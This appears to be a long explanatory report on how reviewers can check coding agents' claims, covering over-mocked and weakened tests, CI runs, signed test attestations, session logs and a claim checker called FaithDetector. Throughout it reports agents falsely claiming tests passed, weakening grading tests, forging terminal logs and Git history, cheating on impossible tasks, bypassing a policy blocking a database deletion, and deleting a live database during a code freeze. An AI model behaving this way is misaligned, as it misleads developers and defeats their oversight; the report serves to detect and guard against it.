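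Yang and colleagues describe a plugin for OpenCode that passed a 19-millisecond test with a mock client but hung in real use. The test never touched OpenCode's actual services. The agent hedged by writing that the plugin "should" start normally, but it also assured the user that startup wouldn't hang. Yang and colleagues suggest that it could have reported the 19-millisecond test with the mock client and added, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked." The user would then have known what to try next.

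Agents add mocks somewhat more often than people do. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined over 1.2 million commits from 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. Among commits that added or changed tests, 36% of the agents' commits (3,934 of 11,035) introduced mocks, compared with 26% of other commits (40,966 of 158,326).

All the commits date from 2025, so the study doesn't cover models released in 2026. The gap also shrinks when agents and people work on the same project. In repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the typical rates were 27% for agents and 24% for others, a difference that Hora and Robbes call negligible. In repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the rates were 36% and 28%, which they call a small effect.

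The study found mocks by searching for words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake" in the names used in test code. This method can't distinguish a sensible mock from a harmful one, so the figures don't show that agents' tests are over-mocked. But they are a reason for a reviewer to search new tests for those words and check whether a mock has replaced the part that the agent was supposed to fix.

### Do agents weaken or delete tests?

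If a test fails, an agent can make it pass by fixing the code or by changing the test. In the date-parsing project, it could replace the assertion about 31 December with this one:

```python
    assert parse_date("31/12/2026") is not None
```

The test would now pass with any date. The test count would stay at 230, the log would show a real pass, and only the diff would reveal the change.

The best evidence from real projects suggests that agents change and delete existing tests less often than people do. Milanese and colleagues compared 18,375 pull requests that agents had helped write with 95,759 that showed no trace of an agent, all merged between January 2025 and April 2026 in 391 Java repositories. Among changes of similar size in the same repository, the odds of adding tests were 50% to 58% higher when an agent took part. The odds of modifying tests were 24% to 30% lower, and the odds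 of deleting them 23% to 49% lower. When agents helped modify tests, the changes more often added assertions.

These figures count all changes, whether or not they were justified. A person may delete a test for good reason, and Milanese and colleagues cite older research in which developers usually deleted tests because the code being tested no longer existed. The study also covers only merged pull requests, so the data wouldn't include cases where an agent deleted a failing test and the reviewer rejected the change.

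Models sometimes weaken tests during training, where they earn rewards for passing them. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding model at Microsoft Research and looked for attempts to cheat. An automatic search flagged 21.3% of the model's runs as suspicious, for example because the model had edited test files. A panel of language models then confirmed cheating attempts in 2.5% of the runs, most of which involved weakening the tests that would grade the work.

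None of the attempts succeeded. When the model altered a grading test, the system overwrote it with the original. The 2.5% comes from a small research model, so it isn't an estimate for Codex or Copilot, but a reviewer can use the same defence. In a separate copy of the agent's branch, these commands restore the main branch's tests and run them on the agent's code:

```text
git checkout origin/main -- tests/
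pytest -q
```

Restoring the original tests reverses the agent's deletions and rewrites but leaves its new test files in place. If a restored test fails, that isn't proof of cheating, because the task may have required the old behaviour to change, but it shows the reviewer which tests need an explanation. The tool in *Assay* automates part of this check by rejecting a passing result when someone has deleted the failing test.

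### What does an independent CI run settle?

A successful CI run on the latest commit shows that the test command ran, finished successfully and tested the delivered code. The CI log normally contains the full output, unless the project's configuration filters it.

Suppose CI runs the date-parsing project's tests on the commit from 14:12, on a machine with a database, and prints "3 failed, 227 passed". The three failures are among the 18 tests that the agent's run had skipped. They fail because the last commit renamed the date function without updating the import page's call to it. The agent's test run couldn't have found this serious error, both because it lacked a database and because it happened before that commit.

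The agent corrects the name, and CI prints "230 passed". The reviewer's only remaining question is whether the tests exercise the changed behaviour. If no test includes a date like 05/06/2026, the page may still swap the day and month.

CI can't solve this problem, because it runs whatever tests the repository contains, including the agent's own. If the agent has misunderstood the task, its tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding. In the 11 over-claims that Dhuri found, Codex CLI's own tests passed while most of the hidden tests failed, so a CI run with only Codex's tests would have passed too. Tests that someone else wrote, or that the developer specified before the agent began, are much stronger evidence.

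The reviewer also has to check whether the agent changed the CI configuration. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) compared agents' build success rates with and without such changes. Four of the five agents had higher rates with the changes, with differences ranging from 1.91 percentage points for Devin to 6.08 for Claude Code. The paper interprets this as suggesting that agents don't make builds less reliable when they edit the configuration. That is reasonable, but removing a failing check would also raise the success rate, so the figures can't rule out that some agents made CI easier to pass.

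By default, CI on Copilot's pull requests needs approval for every push, not just the first. A reviewer who approved a run on the second commit may therefore have no result for the third. A missing result usually means that nobody has clicked GitHub's "Approve and run workflows" button, and is not evidence that the tests failed.

Cursor takes a different approach and has its cloud agents try to repair CI failures on the pull requests they create. The feature works only with GitHub Actions and, for now, only on Cursor's Teams plan. When a check fails, the agent receives a follow-up, makes another attempt and pushes again. It doesn't respond if:

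- a person has pushed a new commit to the branch
- the user has sent the agent a follow-up message
- the same check already fails on the commit that the pull request started from
- the pull request has already had 10 follow-ups for CI failures

The limit applies to the whole pull request, so one test that keeps failing can use up all ten attempts. The agent then stops, and the check stays red until someone intervenes. A developer can also stop the repairs earlier by commenting `@cursor autofix off`.

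Automatic repair saves the developer from relaying error messages, but it makes a green check harder to interpret. The agent keeps trying until CI passes, which can happen because it weakened a test rather than fixed the code. If CI passed only after several repairs, the reviewer should read the commits made after the first failure and look for changes to tests and CI files.

CI results affect what people merge. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), a study of more than 33,000 pull requests by agents, lists failed builds, duplicated work and unwanted features among the main reasons that actively reviewed changes were rejected. A change that adds an unwanted feature can still pass every test.

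### Signed test results

A CI result is useful only to people who can open it and trust the page that displays it. An attestation is a signed statement about a piece of software that someone can check later and elsewhere, for example before installing the software on a company's servers. The most common format comes from in-toto, an open-source project for recording how software gets made.

As *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains, an in-toto statement names one or more subjects (the things it is about), a predicate type (the kind of statement it is) and a predicate (the content). One of the predicate types is for test results. In simplified form, a statement about the date-parsing fix could look like this:

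```json
{ "subject": [{ "digest": { "gitCommit": "4b7e90c..." } }],
  "predicateType": "test-result/v0.1",
  "predicate": {
    "result": "PASSED",
    "configuration": [{ "name": "ci.yml" }],
    "passedTests": ["test_day_first", "..."],
    "failedTests": [] } }
```

The signature usually comes from the CI job. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* describes how a job can sign with Sigstore, a free signing service, without storing a permanent secret key. Its example signs a description of an AI agent, but the same method works for test results:

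1. The CI job checks out the commit, runs the tests and writes the statement.
2. The job obtains a token from GitHub that identifies which project and workflow it belongs to.
3. Sigstore verifies the token and issues a certificate that links a signing key to that identity and expires within minutes.
4. The job signs the statement, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log.
5. Anyone who later relies on the result checks that the signature is valid, that it came from the expected workflow, and that the subject matches the commit they are about to use.

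The comparison in the last step would show that the 14:07 test run was outdated, because its statement would list an earlier commit. Codex's terminal citations have no field for the commit. The statement is less helpful with skipped tests, because its format has lists for tests that passed, failed or produced warnings, but none for tests that didn't run. A reviewer who saw "PASSED" could miss the 18 skipped tests unless someone compared the lists with the whole suite.

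SLSA, a set of security standards for building software, uses the same in-toto format for another purpose. Its provenance statements record which source code, build system and settings produced a program. They help show that nobody swapped the program for another one, but a statement can be valid even if the program fails its tests. SLSA also defines a verification summary, which records the SLSA level that a program met. That level describes the security of the build, not whether the program handles dates correctly.

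*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) cautions against treating any of these statements as automatic proof that software meets its requirements. A signature protects a test result from later changes and identifies who or what issued it. If the agent had weakened `test_day_first` before the CI run, the attestation would accurately record that the test passed, but the pass would not show that the code meets its requirements.

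No commercial cloud agent appears to issue signed test results. Copilot signs its commits, but the signature doesn't cover test runs. Cursor's machines can obtain short-lived identity tokens similar to those in Red Hat's example, but Cursor offers them for logging in to other services and doesn't mention signing test results.

The closest example is OpenFab, an open-source project that the TODO Group (2026) describes. OpenFab turns a written request into a specification with criteria that software can check. It then writes the code, runs the checks and signs an attestation only if they pass. It can also require several people to approve a merge, and it records their approval as evidence. Since OpenFab generates the criteria itself, a person still has to check that they match the request. If the criteria for the date-parsing fix mentioned only 31/12/2026, OpenFab could sign an attestation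 for code that swaps the day and month in other dates.

A team can already produce signed test results for an agent's changes by adding a signing step to its own CI. Signing in CI is better than signing on the agent's machine, where the agent could change the files or the test command before signing. The team would still need to protect the CI configuration, for example by requiring a person to approve any change to it.

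## Do the records expose actions that never happened?

A complete session log can expose an action that an agent reported but never performed, because the log contains no command that could have performed it. OpenAI disclosed in its May 2025 safety document that, before launch, an early version of Codex often falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as modifying code that didn't exist.

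### How OpenAI trained Codex to admit failure

OpenAI's worry was that users would believe the agent had edited, built or deployed something when it hadn't.

To train codex-1 out of this habit, OpenAI needed many tasks that the model would struggle with. It made some by altering real environments and generated others artificially. In some tasks, key files were missing from the container, and in others the container held a different repository from the one the request assumed.

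OpenAI then trained the model on these tasks with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and rewards or penalties shape its later behaviour. It penalized the model for results that were inconsistent with its actions and rewarded it for correctly acknowledging missing resources, limits of the environment and uncertainty. For example, if one task had been the date-parsing bug with `imports/dates.py` removed, an attempt that ended in "Fixed; all 212 tests pass" would have earned a penalty, and one that ended in "I couldn't find the date parser" would have earned a reward.

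OpenAI measured the effect of the training on a synthetic set of tasks with unexpected container or code states. Before the training, the agent correctly stated in 15% of the samples that it couldn't complete the task. Afterwards, it did so in 85%.

That is a large improvement, but the test tasks resembled the training tasks, so the gain on a developer's real requests could be smaller. The document doesn't give the number of samples or the share of feasible tasks on which the trained model wrongly gave up. That share matters because an agent that answered "I couldn't complete this" every time would score a perfect 1.0 on this test.

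### What system cards reported in 2026

System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, still described false reports in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, gives examples of Mythos 5 falling short of human researchers. In one, Claude said it had tested its work end to end when it had not. In another, it concluded from a test it never ran that it had found a security issue. Claude also reported a production release as healthy without checking it sufficiently.

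According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the card, Anthropic's account of these failures covers 886 real sessions of internal use, in which Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort. These failures are harder to excuse than early Codex's false claims, which were about work it could not do. Anthropic picked the examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often Mythos 5 makes false claims.

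The card also contains a test of whether models summarize code honestly. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a company's blog post about the card, puts the new model's rate of dishonest summaries at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. A rate that high suggests Anthropic designed the test to provoke dishonest summaries, so neither figure is a good estimate for ordinary work.

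A model can also respond to an impossible task by cheating. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that on impossible coding problems, Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45.0% of the time. With a prompt that discouraged cheating, the rates fell to 20.0% and 37.5%, respectively. A model that cheats may leave a log with a real test run and a real pass, so a search for missing commands wouldn't catch the cheating.

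Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports a more encouraging result. Anthropic gave the model small data-analysis programs and datasets with planted problems, such as missing values or code that turned broken measurements into zeros. Opus 5 flagged the problem every time, as did Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. But in real use, Mythos 5 had claimed to have run tests that it never ran, so a model that notices flaws in someone else's data can still misreport its own work.

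Anthropic also examined Opus 5's internal activity, using a tool that translates it into short descriptions. When the model invented facts, the descriptions sometimes identified them as fabrications. In one session, a policy stopped the model from deleting rows from a production database. The model considered handing the deletion to the user, but instead used a workaround without asking. Just before it acted, the descriptions suggested that it believed the user had already approved, although the transcript contained no approval.

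These findings come mostly from an early version of Opus 5 and from sessions that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged, so they don't show how common the behaviour is. They also concern internal activity that session logs don't record. Someone reviewing the deletion could still find the workaround in the log and search the conversation for an approval.

### Three errors and the records that expose them

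A false statement about an action can mean that the agent never acted, that it acted on the wrong target, or that the action didn't have the reported effect. The table gives an example of each from the booking site.

| What went wrong | Example | Record that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never acted | It reports testing the import page in a browser but never opened one | A complete session log, which contains no browser command |
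| The agent acted on the wrong target | It pushes the fix to a branch that the pull request doesn't track | The pull request, which still has the old commit |
| The action had no such effect | It starts a deployment, but the server keeps running the old version | A check of the running site that identifies its version |

The log is weaker evidence of the last two errors because it contains a real command that may have succeeded. The reviewer has to check the place the action was meant to change.

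### Finding an action that is missing from the log

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with their commands in sessions from SWE-chat, the same public collection that Yang and colleagues used. They checked 99 claims by hand. Three of the claims they judged unsupported show what a missing action looks like:

- An agent reported "All tests pass." The log had twelve actions, and every command was a text search through the test files. No command ran the tests.
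- An agent reported that it had pushed its changes. The log contained file edits followed by `git diff` and `git status`, which only display the state of the files, but no `git push`.
- An agent reported "Created PR #117." The log contained eleven commands that inspected a CI run, but none that created a pull request.

A quick search could miss all three, because the word "test" appears throughout the first log and the second and third contain many Git or GitHub commands. The reviewer has to look for a command that could have produced the reported result.

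A reported push that never took place is a fabricated action, whatever the agent believed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich hesitate to call these claims fabrications because the agents may have believed they had reached the reported state, but a developer who relies on the report will be missing the same commits either way.

An action can also happen without the expected command appearing in the log. A build script might run the tests, and some products push commits or open pull requests through their own software. In Codex, the user can open the pull request after the agent has finished, so the log may not contain a command for it. Before concluding that an agent invented pull request 117, a reviewer should open it on GitHub and see who created it and when.

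This check is manageable for most sessions. The median session in the study had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Starting with the claims and looking for matching commands is quicker than reading the log from the beginning.

A reviewer can use the agent's plan to decide which claims to check. In the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. The further they departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plan rather than the log (a rank correlation of 0.55). If the agent planned to run the whole test suite and later reports that it did, the reviewer should therefore check that it didn't drop the step.

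The comparison used only six broad types of action, such as reading, writing and executing, so it can't show that any particular claim was false. A language model extracted the plans, and in a hand-checked sample, about one in five of the steps it extracted was not in the agent's text.

Readers can sometimes spot a missing action faster in the diff than in the log. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that had to add tooltips, the short explanations that appear when a user points at something. It reported "7 locations updated" and counted a button on a chart among them. The agent had created a shared tooltip and imported it into the chart's file, but never attached it to the button. The log contained real edits to the right file, but a reader could see in the diff that the file never used the tooltip it imported.

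Checking a claim that the agent left something alone requires the diff as well as the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted a claim such as "I did not modify the config" as supported if no logged action touched the file. This rule is reasonable for a large study, but a command that reformats a whole folder can change a file without naming it.

The diff also shows whether an agent has undone a change. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who told an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent claimed that it had reverted the file and that `git diff` showed no changes. According to the developer's report, the changes were still there. Running `git diff` again would have shown that the agent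 had not reverted the file and had misreported the command's output.

### When the agent acted on the wrong target

In the case where an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", its log contained a successful push. But the agent had pushed to the main repository, and the pull request came from a contributor's fork, a separate copy of the repository that the contributor controlled.

The user noticed the problem because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent then pushed to the branch name it expected, again in the main repository, and the pull request didn't change. It then found the fork, pushed the commit there, and confirmed that the pull request pointed to the new commit and had no conflicts. The same check after the first push would have exposed the error. A successful push only confirms that some repository accepted the commit.

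An agent can also reach the right branch too late, as in Yang and colleagues' case of a fix that was "already on that PR" after the pull request had merged. Comparing the merge time with the commit time exposes this. A reviewer can also ask Git which branches contain the commit:

```text
git fetch
git branch -r --contains 4b7e90c
```

If `origin/main` isn't in the list, that commit hasn't reached the main branch. This test gives a false alarm if someone squashed the commits while merging, because the main branch then contains the same edits under a different identifier. In that case, the reviewer has to look for the edit itself.

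The wrong target can also be another part of the same program. In another case from Yang and colleagues, a user wanted an error message to appear on a card describing an AI model. The agent edited a list on the Settings page and reported that the message would appear on the card. The diff contained a sensible edit, so a reviewer could have caught the error only by knowing which file produced the card or by opening the page.

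### When the action did not have the reported effect

An agent reported a service as "deployed and healthy" based on a health result for an older commit. Later checks found that the old process was still running and the new build hadn't started.

A second health check might not have helped, because the old version was healthy. The reviewer needed to know which version was running, which is easy to check if the service displays its current commit. Otherwise, the reviewer could try something that only the new version does, such as importing a day-first date on the booking site.

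Some effects appear only in an environment that the agent isn't using. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported pushing a fix for a check that failed on Windows. After further attempts, the user replied that the check was "still failing in CI" and offered to move the session to a Windows machine. A reader could confirm the push from the log, but would need a run on Windows to know whether the fix worked.

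An agent can also write code that looks complete but does nothing. *AgentSWE* calls this a "hollow runtime" and lists it among the recurring failures of its builders. When the builders created an agent from scratch and scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible examples, the delivered program averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. The files existed and the visible results were real, so a reviewer reading only the logs would have had little warning.

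### How rare are invented actions?

The chart button case is one of the misreported actions that make up 3.8% of claims in Yang and colleagues' catalogue. The agent did most of the work it described but left out one step, so the group includes more than wholly invented actions. Those must make up less than 3.8% of claims in this sample.

The sample is much weaker evidence of how often agents invent actions in general, because it contains only errors that users noticed and agents admitted. An agent that keeps repeating a false claim, as the one with the configuration file did, is included only if it eventually admits the error.

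Even if all 56 claims that Yang and colleagues couldn't classify were misreported actions, such actions would make up about 17% of the enlarged sample, far less than overstated success. Their random sample of 435 reports would give a better estimate, but the paper doesn't break down that sample's unfaithful claims by type.

Al Hasan and Biswas found a larger share in another collection of complaints. They searched 16,586 public bug reports about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures. In 86 of these (15.7%), the agent claimed to have done or investigated something without evidence that it had. In 53 (9.7%), it forged evidence, such as a fake terminal log. One agent caused a crash, then invented a Git history that shifted the blame for its changes.

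These are shares of safety failures that users considered worth reporting, so they probably overrepresent serious cases. Al Hasan and Biswas label the two groups "deception" and "fabrication" to describe patterns in the output, and make no claim about what the model intended. A reviewer who has the harness's own record can easily check a message for forged evidence, because the real command output is stored separately. A reviewer who has only the message can't tell forged output from real output.

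### Where logs fall short

A missing command is good evidence of an invented action only if the log is complete. When Tang and colleagues used a language model to filter out doubtful cases of misbehaviour, they warned it that many products display commands and file changes outside the chat transcript, so a command's absence from the chat doesn't prove that it never ran. A reviewer who has only an exported conversation should get the session log before accusing an agent of inventing a test run.

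The action may also have happened in an earlier session. An agent that resumes a task often works from notes from the earlier session, and its report may cover both. If a claim about testing has no match in the latest log, a reviewer can check the previous session's log next.

Subagents create a similar gap because they typically return only a summary to the agent that coordinates them. In Yang and colleagues' case of the silent audio program, the agent had delegated part of the investigation. The resulting assessment suggested that one component might not be receiving audio, but the final report stated as fact that the component's output "doesn't carry audio data". A reviewer who sees only the main agent's log can catch the change from "might" to "doesn't", but needs the subagent's log to learn what the subagent tested.

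Long output may also be cut off. Tang and colleagues instructed their filter not to treat a marker such as "[truncated]" as evidence of misbehaviour, because the log-processing software inserts it. If the marker replaces the end of a test run's output, the missing text might have included "212 passed" or "3 failed". An exit code may show whether the tests passed; if not, the reviewer has to rerun them. Recorded output also includes any text that the agent's commands print, so its value as evidence depends on the program that produced it.

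The largest gap in the records is what happens on systems outside the agent's machine. The harness records the command the agent sends and the response it receives, but not what the other system does afterwards. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, an online coding service, deleted a live database. Al Hasan and Biswas report that it had run unauthorized commands during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software. A log could show the deletion command, but the owner would have to inspect the database and its backups to learn what had survived.

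OpenAI reduced this risk in the first version of Codex by cutting off internet access while the agent worked, so it could not connect to an external database. The restriction also gives reviewers a simple way to catch some invented actions. If an agent without internet access reports that it checked the live booking site, the claim must be false.

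## Who checks the records, and can software do it?

If an agent claims that all tests pass without having run them, its log will contain no test command, but someone has to open the log to notice. Developers who have described how they oversee agents mostly mention reading code, test results and summaries. They tend to skim the log, if they look at it at all.

### What developers read and what they skip

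For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used coding agents at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. They rarely watched an agent work. Most never looked at its displayed reasoning on their own initiative, and the few who checked the reasoning or the list of actions only glanced at it. Some noticed trouble only because an agent was taking unusually long.

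Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers could do this because they had split their work into small tasks. The agents finished quickly, and the results were easy to check. That explanation may not apply to a cloud session that runs for most of an hour.

Once the agent had finished, the developers relied on shortcuts. Several judged the work by the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. This is risky because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps on average.

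Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said test results were easier to review than the code. Another was willing to stop reading the code, but only if a person took full responsibility for the tests. An agent that writes both the code and the tests doesn't meet that condition.

Many developers also skimmed summaries and explanations. One compared the agent's explanation with its work and was satisfied that it "did the right thing based on what it said". That comparison can reveal where the work departs from the explanation, but not whether the explanation itself is wrong.

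The developers trusted agents most in the areas they knew least about. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when their results agreed, although both can make the same mistake.

The developers had practical reasons for these habits. Agents produce a lot of code, and code is slower to read when someone else wrote it. Each correction can also change other parts of the program, so the developer has to review everything again. They also read more when the stakes were higher. One developer who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

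Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and all had experience with agents. The interviews show that some experienced users have these habits, but not how common the habits are.

A larger survey had different results. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. For AI pull requests, 55.2% said they most often felt ready to approve once they could reason through all the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for pull requests by people. The share who relied most on tests of the risky behaviour was 23.8% for AI pull requests and 41.0% for those by people. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

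The two groups may have been describing different tasks. The interviewed developers were checking agents they had instructed themselves, while the survey asked about reviewing a submitted pull request. People may also describe stricter standards in a survey than they apply when they are busy.

### How often do reviewers open session logs?

No one appears to have published a count of who checks these records. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents to rank eight review activities, such as running the code and checking the tests, by how much time they take. Reading the agent's log was not one of the eight.

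GitHub makes Copilot's logs public for public repositories. *AgentLogs* (2026) and *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) both draw on these logs. A session log records what the agent did, but it doesn't show who read the log afterwards.

Recorded reviews offer some indirect evidence of who checks the records. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 50.2% of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that in repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, 71.08% of the agents' pull requests were reviewed, but 57.63% of those were reviewed only by AI agents. A person therefore left a recorded review on about 30% of the agents' pull requests in those repositories.

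Given these figures, a reviewer can't assume a colleague has already checked the agent's claims. The figures don't measure how many changes went unread, though, because a maintainer can also read a pull request and its log without commenting.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience with agents' pull requests, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, and the approval rate for people's pull requests in the same repositories fell.

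The paper attributes this to habituation: reviewers approve more and inspect less as the workload grows. That is plausible, but experienced reviewers may also have learned which changes need little comment. Telling the two apart would require counting the faults that reviewers let through.

### The cost of challenging a claim

When an unfaithful claim gets past review, someone may have to deal with it later. Yang and colleagues traced 286 cases from the user's objection to the last step that dealt with the problem. A few of their measures cover slightly fewer cases.

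| Follow-up per case | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further user turns | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Tool calls by the agent | 35.19 | 19 | 85.8 |
| Recorded minutes | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32.31 |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of cases took much longer than the rest.

The minutes measure the time that the model spent responding and its tools spent running, with overlapping periods counted once. The developer may have been doing something else during that time. The count also leaves out the gap between the agent's message and the developer's next one, when the developer might be reading, thinking or trying out the software. The developer's own working time could therefore be lower or higher than 12.71 minutes.

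Some of this follow-up would have been necessary even without the false statement. In the case where the agent had pushed to the wrong repository, the follow-up included pushing the commit to the right one.

But a wrong report can create extra work. The agent that miscounted its to-do files had also written the wrong total into the project's status file. After the user questioned the number, the agent had to correct the file in a pull request.

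Users showed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. Some of the dissatisfaction probably came from software that still didn't work.

Agents seldom fix such problems without being told. Tang and colleagues found a visible resolution in only 9.33% of episodes of all kinds, and 91.49% of those resolutions required an explicit correction from the developer. The second figure is high partly because the study included an episode only if the developer had objected to something.

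### Giving the log to an AI reviewer

Software might read session logs when people don't have time to. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether logs help an AI reviewer find faults in code. Three combinations of model and harness each completed 113 programming tasks, producing 339 changes. A reviewer based on GPT-5.6 Sol then examined each change, with or without the log.

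The researchers scored the reviews against 882 reference comments describing faults. A model wrote these comments by comparing each change with a solution that the reviewer never saw. When the researchers tried a similar method on 100 pull requests written by people, it recovered about 81% of the human reviewers' comments, so the references are reasonable but imperfect.

With only the diff and the repository, the reviewer found an average of 23.03% of the reference comments. Access to the full log raised this to 25.87%, but the reviewer retrieved only about 10% of the log's text. The log helped in only four of the six combinations of coding setup and review tool.

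A more structured method raised the average to 30.35%. Before looking at the code, the reviewer read the log and wrote a list of questions. Each question cited a log entry and named a place in the code, a case that might fail and a way to check it. For the 51 reference comments that explained why a change had failed its task, the share rose from 22.90% to 40.40%.

In one example, an agent added a feature to cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects. Developers can register their own conversion functions, and the agent wrote that the new feature would still use them. The AI reviewer tested this by registering a function that always returned 999. The new feature returned 1, so it had ignored the function. The agent's statement was wrong, but the reviewer knew exactly what to test because the agent had written it down.

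Even the best method missed about 70% of the reference comments, and the AI reviewer sometimes found faults from the diff alone that it missed with the structured method. Luo and colleagues therefore make a good case for giving the log to an AI reviewer, but not for dropping human review. Their study also measured faults in the code rather than errors in the agent's account of it, and either can occur without the other.

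Software can also help people read long logs. *Agent ATO* (2026) presents a tool that turns the log of the coding agent Pi into a timeline of actions such as searches, edits and commands. A developer could use the timeline to see whether any command ran after the last edit.

### How FaithDetector checks a report

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to check the claims in a work report. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and works as follows:

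1. FaithDetector receives the complete report and the conversation and tool records from before it. It doesn't see later messages, in which the user might have objected.
2. It picks out the checkable claims, such as "all 212 tests pass".
3. It compares each claim with the records. The researchers' catalogue of errors guides the search, so FaithDetector looks for misread results, evidence that belongs to something else, overstated success and unproven explanations.
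4. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, and gives the relevant excerpts, its evidence and its reasons.

Suppose the log of the date-parsing session showed that the agent had run only one folder of tests. FaithDetector should then label that claim unfaithful and quote the test command, so the developer could confirm the label by reading one line. This would resemble a terminal citation, except that a separate checker would have chosen the evidence.

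To test whether this procedure helps, the researchers gave the same model the same reports and records and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They compared both methods on 2,356 claims that their annotators could settle.

The table shows the results for unfaithful claims. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that raised an alarm. The counts are calculated from the published rates and the total of about 484 unfaithful claims.

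| | FaithDetector | Plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Unfaithful claims caught | about 421 | about 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | about 63 | about 195 |
| False alarms | about 42 | about 78 |

FaithDetector caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms than the plain question did. The plain question lacked both the catalogue and the fixed form of answer, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the procedure made the difference.

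A developer who checked only the claims FaithDetector flagged would have examined about 463 claims instead of 2,356, but would have missed the roughly 3% of unflagged claims that were unfaithful. That is a large reduction in checking for routine work, but a developer about to deploy a payment system should check the most important claims whether or not FaithDetector flags them.

FaithDetector's precision would be lower for an agent that makes fewer unfaithful claims. About 21% of the claims in this sample were unfaithful. If only 5% were, and FaithDetector's error rates stayed the same, 1,000 claims would produce about 43 correct alarms and 21 false ones. About a third of the alarms would be false, which could lead developers to ignore them all.

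FaithDetector caught the report that described a list with a "Load more" button as having "infinite scroll", but the answer to the plain question was that the implementation summary contained no clear unfaithful claims.

FaithDetector was too strict about the claim that `npm install` had created a file of package versions. The annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never confirmed that the file existed. A developer could check for the file in seconds, but many such alarms would soon become tiresome.

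### Can developers rely on automated checks?

FaithDetector can only compare a report with the records it receives. If an exported log lacks the test output, or a server fails after the agent's last command, those records don't contain the evidence needed to judge the claim. The published accuracy doesn't cover such cases, because the researchers left out claims that their annotators couldn't settle.

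FaithDetector's two verdicts also fit such claims poorly, since "unfaithful" would be an unsupported accusation against the agent and "faithful" would give false assurance. The annotators could also mark a claim "unresolved", and a checker for everyday use would probably need that option too.

Outside reviewers may have no log to check. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* notes that most coding agents leave no public logs. A volunteer who reviews a pull request from one of these agents would have to ask the person who ran the agent for the log.

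The accuracy figures may also be too high. Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations could share errors with FaithDetector. If the researchers and FaithDetector had both treated Biome's line "No fixes applied" as proof of clean code, FaithDetector would have accepted the false claim "All clean" and the researchers would have counted that as correct. The recall figure also doesn't cover claims that nobody extracted from the reports.

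This objection casts more doubt on the exact figures than on the general result, because both methods were tested against the same annotations and the gap between them was large. FaithDetector also shows its evidence, so other researchers can check a sample of its verdicts by hand. That sample should include reports from other agents and from private company projects, because the test covered only public projects whose developers had chosen to log their sessions.

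The risk grows if AI developers use such a checker in training. An agent rewarded for passing the check may learn to satisfy the checker without becoming more accurate. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools will return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge but didn't make the predictions more accurate.

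A coding agent could also avoid false claims by writing less. "I improved date handling" is hard to disprove, but it gives the reviewer almost nothing to check. The agent that counted a chart button among its seven new tooltips could have avoided the error by dropping the claim. A better report would have listed the updated locations and the button that still needed a tooltip.

The researchers suggest detecting both problems by keeping the agent's work the same and varying only the report. One version would overstate the work, another would describe it accurately, and a third would hedge too much. A good evaluation should give all three the same score for the work and different scores for reporting. Nobody has yet shown that training on such scores makes reports more accurate without making agents less productive.

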